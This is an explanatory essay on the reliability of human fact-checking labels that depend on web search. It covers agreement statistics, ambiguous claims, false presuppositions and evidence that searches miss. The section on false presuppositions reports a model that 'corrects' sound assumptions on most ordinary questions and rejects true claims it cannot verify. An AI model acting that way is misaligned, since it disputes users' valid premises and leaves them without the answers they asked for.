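# Human Labels That Depend on Web Search: How Reliable They Are and What Search-Based Checking Misses

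## What it means to label a claim by searching the web

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test items, each with an answer that counts as correct. A program can compute the answers to sums, but when the items are claims about the world, an annotator (a person who assigns labels) usually searches the web and decides whether each claim is true, false or impossible to settle. Once the benchmark's builders adopt that decision, it becomes the gold label, against which they score every model.

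Few collections of claims can be labeled without searching the web. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, asked eight experts to sort claims from 29 published datasets by whether an AI system could judge them. Each expert, and a language model that did the same sorting, classified at least half of the claims as impossible to judge without a web search. Some claims can't be judged even with one, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant.

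### One claim from start to finish

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) had annotators check 185,445 short claims against Wikipedia, and its guidance to them included the claim "Shakira is Canadian". An annotator starts by reading the claim, and most will take "Canadian" to mean a citizen of Canada without noticing that it could also mean a person who was born there or who lives there.

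The annotator then searches for the singer's name and finds an encyclopedia entry that describes her as a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer. The annotator can stop there or look for a news report about her passports, and has to decide which pages to trust before picking a label. Thorne and colleagues asked for "not enough information" here, though many people would choose "refuted" because the entry calls her Colombian. A person can hold two citizenships, so the entry does not rule out a Canadian one. For "refuted", they wanted more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

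One person's label seldom becomes the gold label on its own. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) describes a common solution, which is to ask several annotators and combine their answers, for example by majority vote. Other teams have annotators discuss their differences, as in *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), where two annotators worked separately and then talked until they agreed. If a third rater could not break a deadlock, the team dropped the case. The team behind *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for checking text against supplied documents, used an author's own label when the hired annotators produced no majority or had missed relevant evidence.

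In the last step, the model under test receives the claim and returns a label, and a script compares that label with the gold label. If the gold label is "refuted" and the model returns "not enough information", the model loses a point, although its answer would be correct under FEVER's guidance. Ding and colleagues observe that researchers typically treat test-set labels as correct, even though these probably contain as many errors as training labels.

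Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, tried to prevent errors at each of these steps on the open web. They started from articles by professional fact-checkers. One annotator extracted the claim and rewrote it to stand alone, because a sentence like "we have 21 million unemployed" is unclear unless the reader knows who "we" are. Another annotator broke the claim into questions, answered them from web pages and gave a provisional verdict. The search tool was set to show only pages older than the claim. A third annotator then saw the claim, questions and answers, but not the original article, and gave a second verdict. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the search and the check, and if they differed again, the team discarded the claim. The finished dataset has 4,568 claims.

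### The labels and what they are for

The usual three labels are supported, refuted and not enough information, though the names vary. Wang and colleagues use true, false and not-enough-evidence. The difference in wording matters a little, because "supported" describes how a claim relates to some piece of evidence, while "true" describes the world. Schlichtkrull and colleagues add a fourth label for claims on which sources conflict and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Thibault and colleagues had to convert each dataset's labels to true, false, mixed and unknown before they could compare the datasets.

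The same label can mean different things in different datasets. In FEVER, "not enough information" meant that no amount of material in Wikipedia could settle the claim. That is a strong conclusion, given that the team advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. In AVERITEC, the label means that the annotators searched the web and did not find enough evidence.

Benchmark builders use such labels to score either a model's own answers or automatic fact-checkers. To score a model, annotators split its answers into claims and label each one, and the share labelled true measures the model's accuracy. Automatic fact-checkers are programs that take a claim, look for evidence and return a label, which is then compared with the human one. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to test fact-checkers, using 94 ChatGPT responses that contained 661 claims worth checking.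 Their annotators found 159 of the claims false and left 30 undecided. These numbers are not ChatGPT's error rate, because the responses were chosen as likely to contain errors. When a human label is wrong, a model being scored gets undeserved credit or blame for a claim, while a fact-checker can be penalised for finding better evidence than the annotator did.

### Searching compared with reading a supplied document

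Much of what researchers know about labelling claims comes from an easier task, in which the annotator receives the evidence along with the claim. *Fact or Fiction* (2020), a dataset of scientific claims, is an example. Annotators were shown everything relevant to the decision, one claim and one abstract from a scientific paper, and marked the pair as "supports", "refutes" or "no info".

Searching the web changes the meaning of the "no info" label most. When an annotator checks a claim against a single abstract, "no info" means that those few hundred words don't settle the claim, and anyone who doubts the label can reread them. When the annotator searches the open web, it means only that they found nothing that settles the claim. Anyone who doubts that label has to search again, and a second failed search adds little evidence that there is nothing to find.

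Many projects fall in between. FEVER's annotators had to look for evidence, but only in the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. In Factcheck-Bench, a program fetched about five snippets of web text for each claim before a person looked at it. The snippets were enough for 439 of the 661 claims, but annotators had to do their own searches for the other 222.

### Why two careful people differ

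Annotators may read the same claim differently. FEVER's guidance discusses the claim "David Beckham was with United". Its annotators could easily take "United" to mean Manchester United because they knew which Wikipedia page the claim came from. Someone without that page could take it to mean several other things, including an airline. Much smaller differences in wording can also lead to disagreement. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers, reports a case where annotators disagreed because the claim used "can" and the evidence used "could".

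Annotators checking the same claim may also find different evidence. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), which used Wikipedia's text and tables, pairs of annotators chose the same evidence for only 42% of claims. When the evidence was identical, agreement on the verdict reached 0.92, and *FEVEROUS* concludes that most disagreement starts with the evidence. That is probably right, but the 0.92 figure somewhat overstates the support for it, since claims that lead two people to the same evidence are likely to be the easy ones. Different evidence also does not always produce a different label. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had claims labelled twice, one annotator looked up where South Africa ranked in Africa for alcohol consumption and another looked up litres per person, and either could be a sound way to check the claim.

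People can weigh the same evidence differently. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian", two annotators read the same sentence about a Colombian singer, and only one thinks it settles whether the claim is true. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020) gave annotators five candidate passages for each claim about the climate and asked whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. Agreement was only 0.334, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators didn't have to search for anything, so the difficulty was in reading and weighing the passages.

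Annotators also make mistakes, such as misreading a name, miscounting the cells of a long table, or overlooking the one false detail in a long claim. VERISCORE and FEVEROUS both list errors of this sort.

Separating these causes of disagreement helps because each needs a different fix, and a disagreement rate alone combines them. An unclear claim needs rewriting, thin evidence needs more searching, and a dispute over how to weigh evidence needs a written rule like FEVER's on dual citizenship. A second look will catch most slips, which are the only cause that is plainly an annotator's mistake. When the VeriTrail team reviewed claims on which its annotators had disagreed, some cases were errors and others were reasonable differences in how people had understood the claim or the evidence.

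### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the number of items. Imagine that annotators A and B each label the same 200 claims:

| | B: supported | B: refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| A: refuted | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 145 + 25 = 170 claims, or 85%, but they would often have agreed without reading anything. Each labels 80% of the claims "supported" and 20% "refuted." If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "supported" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and "refuted" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%.

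Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which appear in many papers on fact-checking, also correct for chance agreement and can handle more than two annotators.

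Kappa falls when one label dominates, even if raw agreement stays put. Holding raw agreement at 85%:

| Share of claims that each annotator calls "supported" | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.17 |

When most items get the same label, annotators agree more often by chance, and each disagreement lowers a chance-corrected agreement score by more. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an extreme case. If 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators would agree on 90.5% of them by chance alone, so a pair who agree on 90% have done worse than chance.

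The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

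Kappa was low because the examiners hardly agreed on which dogs to fail, and raw agreement hid this because fails were rare. At least one examiner failed eight dogs, but both failed only one of those eight. The 200 claims above have a milder form of the same problem. At least one annotator called 55 of them refuted, but both did so for only 25. Those 55 claims matter most in a benchmark meant to test whether models can spot false claims.

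The choice of formula can also change how reliable a dataset appears. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had 100 of their claims annotated a second time and reported a kappa of 0.619, which they call substantial. Because their labels are unbalanced (about 60% of the claims are refuted), they used a version of kappa that treats all four labels as equally likely by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which uses the actual proportions of the labels, gives 0.503 for the same data, which is only "moderate" on the best-known scale for interpreting kappa. The first figure implies that the annotators gave matching labels on roughly 71% of the claims. An earlier check had already removed persistent disagreements, so agreement on a fresh sample would probably be lower. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that no set of thresholds for such scores is universally accepted, and recommends that researchers publish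 confidence intervals alongside them. The interval for a sample of 100 claims would be wide.

Agreement scores from three papers are consistent with the idea that having to search lowers agreement. Fact or Fiction, which gave annotators a single abstract, reports a kappa of 0.75. FEVER, where annotators searched within Wikipedia, reports 0.68, and AVERITEC's comparable figure for the open web is 0.50. But the claims, the annotators and the number of labels all differ, and CLIMATE-FEVER scored lower than any of them even though its annotators were given the evidence. The FEVEROUS result is better evidence because it compares claims within one dataset.

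No version of kappa measures whether the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Web search can also lead annotators to make the same error, since two people who type similar queries will probably open the same first result. Kappa's correction for chance doesn't account for this, because it assumes that annotators guess independently. Two annotators who read that Shakira is a Colombian singer, stop there and write "refuted" agree perfectly, but both labels are wrong under FEVER's rule.

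## Deciding what a question or claim actually says

An annotator has to settle what a claim says before searching, because the reading determines what to search for, what counts as evidence and when to stop. *CREPE*, a collection of questions from the discussion site Reddit (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), includes "Why is Hydrogen so common on Earth and Helium quite rare?" An annotator who takes "hydrogen" to mean the gas will learn that it is very rare on Earth and decide that the question rests on a false assumption. Another may take it to mean hydrogen atoms, which are plentiful in water, and see nothing wrong. Both can search well and still give different labels, and more searching won't resolve the disagreement because they are looking for different things.

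### What a question takes for granted

Questions are often harder to interpret than claims because part of what they convey goes unsaid. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without stating it. For example, someone who asks when pandas stopped eating meat presupposes that they once ate it and no longer do. If either part is untrue, no date can answer the question correctly, and the useful reply is to correct the false presupposition.

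Linguists call a presupposition semantic when they can trace it to particular words, as with "stopped" here. A pragmatic presupposition comes from the context and is something the speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept already. Annotators who disagree about a semantic presupposition can point to the word that carries it, but for a pragmatic one they have to judge what the writer assumed.

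Whether a question contains a false presupposition is often debatable. One Reddit user asked, "How do executives hold board of director positions at multiple fortune 500 companies?" The most popular reply explained that boards meet only occasionally, to vote on important matters, and don't handle daily business as a chief executive does. If the user believed that directors run a company from day to day, the question has a false presupposition and the reply corrects it. If the user only wondered how busy people find the time, the reply is an ordinary answer. The wording fits both readings, and no web page records which one the anonymous user had in mind. Yu and colleagues cite work by Jeretic and others (2020) as an example of low agreement even among specialists in formal semantics and pragmatics.

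### Letting the crowd decide

Yu and colleagues studied how often real questions contain false presuppositions, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The questions were hard to label because annotators would disagree about what a writer had assumed, and checking the assumption would require a web search that takes a lot of work and may still miss relevant information.

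To address this, the team gave annotators the most upvoted comment under each question and asked whether it pointed out a wrong assumption. The team reasoned that other forum members share the question writer's background and can tell what the writer meant. It also reasoned that their votes should favour correct comments, and that a correct comment makes an exhaustive search unnecessary. The team instructed annotators to assume that the comment was always right.

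Two annotators worked on each question separately. If either found it too subjective or uninformative, the team dropped it. According to the main text, when the two disagreed on the label, a third annotator joined them and the majority decided. The appendix describes a slightly different procedure, in which two validators reviewed the competing annotations and a third broke any tie. This produced 8,466 labelled questions, about a quarter of which had a false presupposition.

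Many of these presuppositions are hard to spot. In a sample of 50, 14% appeared in a separate clause, as when someone asked why saunas don't burn people "if water has to be 100 to become steam". Another 44% were unstated properties or causal links. For example, a person who asks how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand presumably thinks the blocks are strong, but the top comment said they aren't. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody would ask such a question without holding the belief. That is reasonable for the cement blocks, but much less certain for the executives.

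Upvotes are also weaker evidence of truth than the method needs. In one top comment, a user relied on their own glucose monitor to claim that alcohol doesn't affect blood sugar in people with diabetes. The gold label therefore marks the question as having a false presupposition, although a Wikipedia passage describes an initial rise in blood sugar and a later fall. In another comment, a user said that helicopters can't rescue hikers from Everest because the air is too thin. That question has the gold label "no false presupposition", but Yu and colleagues found passages reporting that helicopters do rescue people there. They don't count such cases as labelling errors, because their annotators never saw the other passages. But the labels are doubtful for someone using the benchmark to score a model.

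### What happened when people searched for themselves

Yu and colleagues then tested how well people could do the task. Two workers labelled 186 questions using the top comment, again taking it as true. They also labelled 186 questions without the comment, searching the web but avoiding Reddit and Quora, where similar questions appear.

The measure was macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of items given that label that should have it) with recall (the share of items that should have the label that were given it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Someone who answered "no false presupposition" every time would be right on 75% of the test questions but score only 42.9, because the F1 for the other label would be zero.

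With the comment, people scored 85.1. When they searched for themselves, they scored 70.9. A classifier trained on the questions alone, with no evidence of any kind, reached 66.9 on the full test set. The team examined 44 errors that people made without the comment:

| Cause of the mismatch | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording, or unclear whether the writer made the assumption | 15 | 34.1% | Hydrogen gas or hydrogen atoms |
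| Unclear whether a correction matters | 4 | 9.1% | "Why do things look darker when wet?", when some things look darker dry |
| Inconsistent information on the web | 10 | 22.7% | Whether pandas ever eat meat |
| Searcher failed to find the evidence | 5 | 11.4% | |
| Searcher made a labelling mistake | 5 | 11.4% | |
| Gold label was wrong | 5 | 11.4% | |

The gold labels in the test came from annotators who had read the top comment and assumed it was right. The workers who scored 85.1 read the same comment under the same assumption, so their score mainly measures whether new readers understand a comment as earlier readers did. It would have been just as high if the comments had been false. The searchers had to guess how strangers had understood each question, and then match a comment they couldn't see. The test therefore can't show that relying on search alone lowers people's accuracy by 14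 points.

The error breakdown supports this view. Only 10 of the 44 mismatches, or 23%, were plainly the searcher's fault. In five others, the gold label was wrong. The remaining 29 involved unclear questions, corrections of doubtful importance or conflicting sources, and in many of these the searcher's label may have been as defensible as the gold one. Some of the conflicts between sources may not be real. One question asked why 78% of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, and the two news reports that disagree about this figure date from 2019 and 2022. Specifying the date the claim refers to might have removed the conflict.

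These workers scored only 85.1 out of 100, even though they had no searching to do and no reason to doubt the comment. Slips and faulty gold labels probably explain part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from different readings of the same two short texts.

The shares in the table are rough. With five errors out of 44, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, and the team sorted the errors itself. The 11.4% also covers only mismatches. A gold label is more likely to be wrong when a careful person has disagreed with it, so the figure doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

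### How the reading changes the count

Estimates of how often people ask questions with false presuppositions vary widely, partly because researchers use different criteria. Yu and colleagues put the share at 25% on one forum. An earlier team found 10% on the same forum. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to that team leaving out comments that reject only part of an assumption. They also estimate a share of less than 5% for Natural Questions, a heavily filtered set of search-engine queries.

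Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 21%. The rate may be higher in fields such as medicine, where people know less about what they're asking about.

The share matters because it can reverse a ranking of methods. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen scored answers from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, 5 meant a clear and justified correction. For a normal question, 5 meant that the model answered without trying to correct anything. They then weighted the two averages by how common each kind of question is:

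expected score = 0.13 × (score on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (score on normal questions)

In their tests of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, on CREPE with web search, the model averaged 3.87 on false-presupposition questions and 5.00 on normal ones when it simply answered the question. Prompting it to look for false presuppositions before answering raised the first score to 4.46 but cut the second to 2.33, because the model "corrected" assumptions that were fine. The weighted expected scores are 4.85 for answering directly and 2.61 for looking for false presuppositions first. The second method would score higher only if more than about 82% of all questions had false presuppositions, so a benchmark made up entirely of such questions would favour the worse method.

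Some of those unwanted corrections may have been right, since CREPE's normal questions include cases like the Everest one. But the model received one of the two lowest scores on 76% of the normal questions, far too many for doubtful gold labels to explain. A separate test suggests that the model checks facts poorly. When the researchers gave it individual presuppositions from questions about cancer and let it search the web, it rejected 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. They conclude that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

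Another way to avoid disputes about what a writer assumed is to choose the assumption first and build the query around it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) takes about 13,000 claims that already had labels and uses queries that presuppose each claim to different degrees. The mildest is a neutral question, and the strongest is a demand for an article with citations to support the claim. The queries are less realistic because a language model wrote most of them, and any mistake in the original labels carries over.

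As of December 2025, models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% at the strongest wording. They did worst on claims labelled "mixed", where only a neutral response counted as correct and they gave one 4–18% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the effect of wording matters to anyone writing test items, because a model can answer two questions about the same claim differently when one sounds more certain.

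### Claims that become unclear when the evidence arrives

Some ambiguities in a claim become apparent only when an annotator reads the evidence. For *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) had workers turn yes-or-no questions from search engine users into claims, then asked annotators whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted them. The claim that "it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" looks clear until the annotator reads that the law concerns secret recording. Some annotators then chose "refuted" because recording openly is legal, while others chose "neutral" because the claim doesn't specify which kind of recording it means.

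Glockner and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the claim leaves out a condition on which its truth depends. An annotator who doesn't know the law can't tell that the condition is missing, so annotators have to keep interpreting the claim after they start searching.

The dataset pairs 10,722 claims with passages, for a total of 51,369 pairs. At least two annotators labeled each pair, and at least five did if either of the first two thought the passage supported or refuted the claim. Agreement on the passage label, corrected for chance, was 0.488. Annotators could flag a pair as uncertain, or as relevant but not decisive. Among pairs with at least five annotations, agreement was 0.553 for those with no flags and 0.206 for those that at least one annotator had flagged.

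Carelessness probably accounts for little of this disagreement. The team reviewed about 12,500 annotation tasks and corrected 3.2% of them for departing from the guidelines. A linguistically trained author also examined most of a sample of 384 items for features that might cause disagreement. Vague words had the strongest association with low agreement, followed by underspecification and inferences about what is merely likely. Even a word as ordinary as "can" may be vague. Seven annotators split among all three labels on the claim "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK", where the verdict depends on whether "can" means that shops sometimes take the coins or that the law allows their use.

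Together with controls such as claim length, these features explained about 37% of the variation in agreement. Glockner and colleagues conclude that disagreement signals ambiguity rather than noise. The evidence supports a weaker version of that conclusion, since most of the variation remains unexplained and some of it could be noise.

They also found low agreement on some vague and underspecified claims that nobody had flagged, which suggests that annotators often don't notice a second reading. Benchmark builders therefore can't rely on an "unclear" button to find ambiguous claims.

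These results complicate the finding from FEVEROUS that most disagreement starts with the evidence. In AMBIFC's most disputed pairs, agreement on which sentences counted as evidence was only 0.264, compared with 0.565 among annotators who had given the same verdict. All the annotators had the same passage, so reading the claim differently may have led them to choose different sentences. But the figures would look the same if their choice of sentences had shaped how they read the claim, and each could easily have influenced the other.

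*VERISCORE* provides a smaller test in which the evidence was also fixed. Three people labelled the same 50 claims using the same search results. All three agreed on 41 claims, two agreed on another seven, and on the last two each person chose a different label. The paper traces the nine disagreements to four causes:

- An annotator made a mistake, such as crediting one writer with the work of another who had a similar name.
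- The wording was open to interpretation, or the claim named a person without making clear which of several people it meant.
- The claim was long and complex. One said that winning a 1968 championship had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists, which requires evidence of the win, the reputation and the link between them.
- The evidence was indirect. For a claim that radioactive waste disposal aims to ensure public health, one result listed protecting the population from releases as a safety objective. Two annotators accepted that as support and one did not.

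Nine cases are too few to say which cause is most common. Unclear claims can also go unnoticed when annotators agree. The annotators unanimously called 15 claims inconclusive, some because they were too general to check (for example, "Martha had passed away"). A user of the dataset would probably take that label to mean that the evidence was missing, not that the claim was too general.

### Telling a wrong label from a second valid one

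Before researchers studied this kind of disagreement in fact-checking, they had found it in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Glockner and colleagues cite several such studies, including Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in which people reached conflicting but valid answers. Benchmark builders therefore have to separate label errors, where the gold label is wrong, from ambiguous items, where more than one label is defensible.

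*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) and *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) both distinguish annotation error from variation by the reasons behind the labels. An error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions, while variation means different labels that are each valid. By this definition, the label alone can't show whether an annotator made an error. For example, two people might both say that the hydrogen question has a false presupposition, one because "hydrogen" can mean the gas and the other because they misread a word.

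In the VariErr dataset, which *EVADE* (2025) describes, annotators explain their labels, and a second round of judging checks whether each explanation supports its label. A label with no valid explanation is probably an error. If two different labels for the same item both have valid explanations, the item is probably ambiguous.

Web search makes this harder, because an explanation can fit the pages the annotator found even when the search was poor. "The encyclopedia calls her Colombian" sounds like a good reason to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, unless the reviewer knows FEVER's rule about dual citizenship. Reviewers of search-based labels would need to see which pages the annotator opened and the rule they were meant to apply.

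The share of disagreement that is error depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two model responses. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. People can legitimately differ more about preferences than about facts, so error probably accounts for a larger share of disagreement in fact-checking.

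*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that label variation is either signal or noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or structured differences between people. The test is meant to guide the choice between merging labels and keeping them separate. However, a test of a whole task doesn't show which kind each item is, and most fact-checking datasets probably contain both.

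### What to do with an ambiguous item

A builder who finds an ambiguous item has five main options, and the Illinois claim shows how they differ.

The simplest option is to **rewrite it** as "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation secretly." Annotators and models then judge the same clear sentence, which needs only one label. Rewriting works best when somebody can spot the problem early. But real people ask the vague version, and Glockner and colleagues point out that FaVIQ, an earlier dataset that used clarified questions, leaves out this natural ambiguity. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still mislead a user who didn't know that secrecy mattered.

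**Adding context** keeps the original words and supplies what is missing, such as the speaker, the date or the conversation around the claim. This suits the paycheck question, which needs only a date. The model must receive the same context as the annotators, but in CREPE's main test it doesn't. One question asks how art that looks like scratches of paint can count as a masterpiece. Yu and colleagues say that, without the comment, it is debatable whether the person asking thinks only technical skill makes a masterpiece. The annotators had the comment, but the model has to reach the same conclusion without it.

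A builder can also **drop the item**. That makes sense for a claim like "Martha had passed away", which nobody could check. But as a general policy, dropping every pair that any annotator flagged would remove 52% of AMBIFC and leave pairs that are easier than what users actually ask. It would also miss the ambiguities that annotators didn't notice, some of which turn up only in an audit of the finished benchmark.

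**Taking the majority label** makes scoring easy and removes occasional errors, so it is useful when the minority labels are mistakes. But when a claim has two reasonable readings, the result depends partly on who labelled it. If 60% of careful readers would call a claim supported and 40% would call it refuted, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators would choose "refuted" about 32% of the time. Using only the majority label can also discard a lot of information. In the test portion of AMBIFC, a single label per pair would ignore 6.6% of the annotations on pairs that nobody had flagged and 33.1% on the rest.

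The last option is to **keep the distribution**, which researchers call a soft label. Seven annotators judged the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" against a passage that said Britain allows it. Five chose refuted, one neutral and one supported, so the soft label is 71% refuted, 14% neutral and 14% supported. One of Glockner and colleagues' measures compares a model's probabilities with these shares:

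score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability and the human share for each label)

A model that assigns 100% to "refuted" scores 0.71 on this claim. One that assigns 60% to "refuted" and 20% to each of the other two labels scores 0.89, because it is closer to how people's labels were split. Training on ambiguous pairs raised the average score on the flagged part of AMBIFC from 0.64 to 0.75.

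Soft labels also have drawbacks. With five annotators, each vote changes a label's share by 20 percentage points. ChaosNLI, a dataset about inference between sentences, used 100 annotators per item, but few projects could pay 100 people to search the web for the same claim. Annotators' slips also become part of the gold label. Under Glockner and colleagues' second measure, a model must name every label chosen by at least 20% of annotators, so with five annotators, a single vote is enough. If each annotation had a 3.2% chance of being a slip, about 15% of items with five annotations would contain at least one.

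Like a disagreement rate, a soft label doesn't show why people differed. Annotators could also write down how they read the claim, which would take little extra work and show whether they had understood it in the same way. If their readings differ, the builder can split the claim into two clear ones, each with its own label. Otherwise, someone can check the reasons and searches for mistakes, and keep the distribution only for the disagreements that remain.

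## Searching for evidence: what it costs and what it misses

Annotators who agree on what a claim says can still label it differently if they find different evidence. Search coverage is the share of the existing relevant evidence that a search finds. Nobody can measure it directly on the open web, because nobody knows how much relevant evidence exists. Researchers can estimate it by comparing several searches, or measure it in a closed library whose relevant pages they have already identified.

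Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a library in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025 to test whether models can find obscure facts online. BrowseComp gives a short answer to each question but doesn't list supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues found some and mixed them with misleading ones to make a library of 100,195 documents. Their tests used models as the searchers, but people can lose evidence at the same steps.

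### Where evidence gets lost

A search engine returns only pages in its index. The annotator may be unable to read a result because the site charges for access, the owner has taken the page down, or the text is in a language the annotator doesn't know.

Chen and colleagues had to drop about a third of BrowseComp's questions, even though they already had the answers. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked it for pages that supported every clue. University students then checked the pages.

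| Step | Questions dropped | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,266 |
| The model returned no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one cited page could not be downloaded | 137 | 1,005 |
| The question failed human checking | 175 | 830 |

Some pages failed to download because the model had generated fake addresses, and others because they were hard to download automatically. In the last step, the most common problem was missing evidence. If the supplied pages didn't contain enough evidence, the students had to search for at least another 20 minutes before giving up. The team also removed 42 questions because they needed distances from Google Maps and 13 because they had ambiguous or multiple answers, so not every dropped question was a failed search.

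Pages can also disappear after an annotator has used them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 335 questions about recent events, gives an example in its instructions to reviewers. One of three reviewers rejects a question because a cited page now returns an error, and a fourth reviewer has to look for the same fact elsewhere. Saving a copy of each page when the annotator reads it would avoid this problem.

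Language is a harder problem. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 questions that native Korean speakers wrote about Korean subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 46% of them correctly, compared with a reported 84% on BrowseComp. We can't attribute the whole gap to language, because the questions differ and the model could make only ten searches for each one. Some failures involved pages with awkward structures, or rare names with several spellings. Question writers weren't allowed to rely on paid or private sources, so anyone can check the answers, but the benchmark can't measure how much evidence a paywall would hide.

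Even when a page is available to the search engine, the wording of the query affects whether it turns up. Chen and colleagues entered each full question as a single query, and their best search method returned 48% of the evidence pages in its first 100 results. GPT-5 used the same method but made about 22 searches per question, with five results each, and found 79% of the evidence pages in no more than about 110 results. Trying different queries and learning from earlier results worked much better than reading further down one list. The questions were puzzles with many clues, so a simple claim may need fewer queries. But an annotator who only searches for the claim as written will probably miss evidence that uses other words.

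The next loss comes from the ranking cut-off, the point in the results list where the searcher stops looking. For the single-query searches, the share of evidence pages found was:

| Search method | First 5 results | First 100 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B, which matches meaning | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

All the missing pages were in the library, but even with the better method, nearly a quarter of the evidence ranked below the first 1,000 results, where no human annotator would look. When the team made the library almost a hundred times larger, the share of evidence in the first five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of that drop may not be real, because the team counted every added document as irrelevant without anyone reading it.

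A searcher can also open the right page and miss the relevant part. Documents in the library average 5,179 words, but in the main tests the models received only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each, roughly 400 words. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the pages containing the answer gave it that early. Allowing GPT-4.1 to open whole pages raised its accuracy from 35% to 44%. When given all the evidence pages, it answered 93% of the questions correctly, so most of its mistakes came from failing to find evidence rather than failing to understand it.

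Finally, the searcher has to decide when to stop, and instructions on this vary widely. FEVER suggested a limit of two or three minutes per claim. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web-search tasks, told people to give up only if they had spent 30 minutes without finding a clear path to a solution. If they had found a path but it was tedious, they could stop after more than an hour, since some tasks can require visiting hundreds of pages. LiveBrowseComp required at least two hours.

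FEVER also measured how much evidence its annotators missed. Experts with no suggested time limit redid 1% of the data and tried to find as much evidence as possible. The regular annotators had found about 72% of the evidence the experts found. True coverage was probably lower, because the experts must have missed some evidence too, and the search covered only Wikipedia.

A "not enough information" label is hard to interpret unless readers know the rule for when annotators stop searching. After a three-minute search, it may mean only that the annotator ran out of time. Annotators paid a fixed fee per claim also earn more per hour by giving up early, which is a good reason to set a minimum search time for that label.

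### Finding a fact and ruling one out

One good source can show that something happened, but showing that it never happened is much harder. For example, an annotator can confirm that a chemist published a novel by finding it in a library catalogue. If the claim is that the chemist never published a novel, the annotator could read fifty pages that don't mention one and still miss a page that identifies a novel published under a pen name.

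Many claims imply that something never happened. To confirm that someone was the first or only person to do something, an annotator has to rule out everyone else. A list meant to be complete, such as an official register of office-holders, lets the annotator do this in one step, but the label then depends on the list actually being complete.

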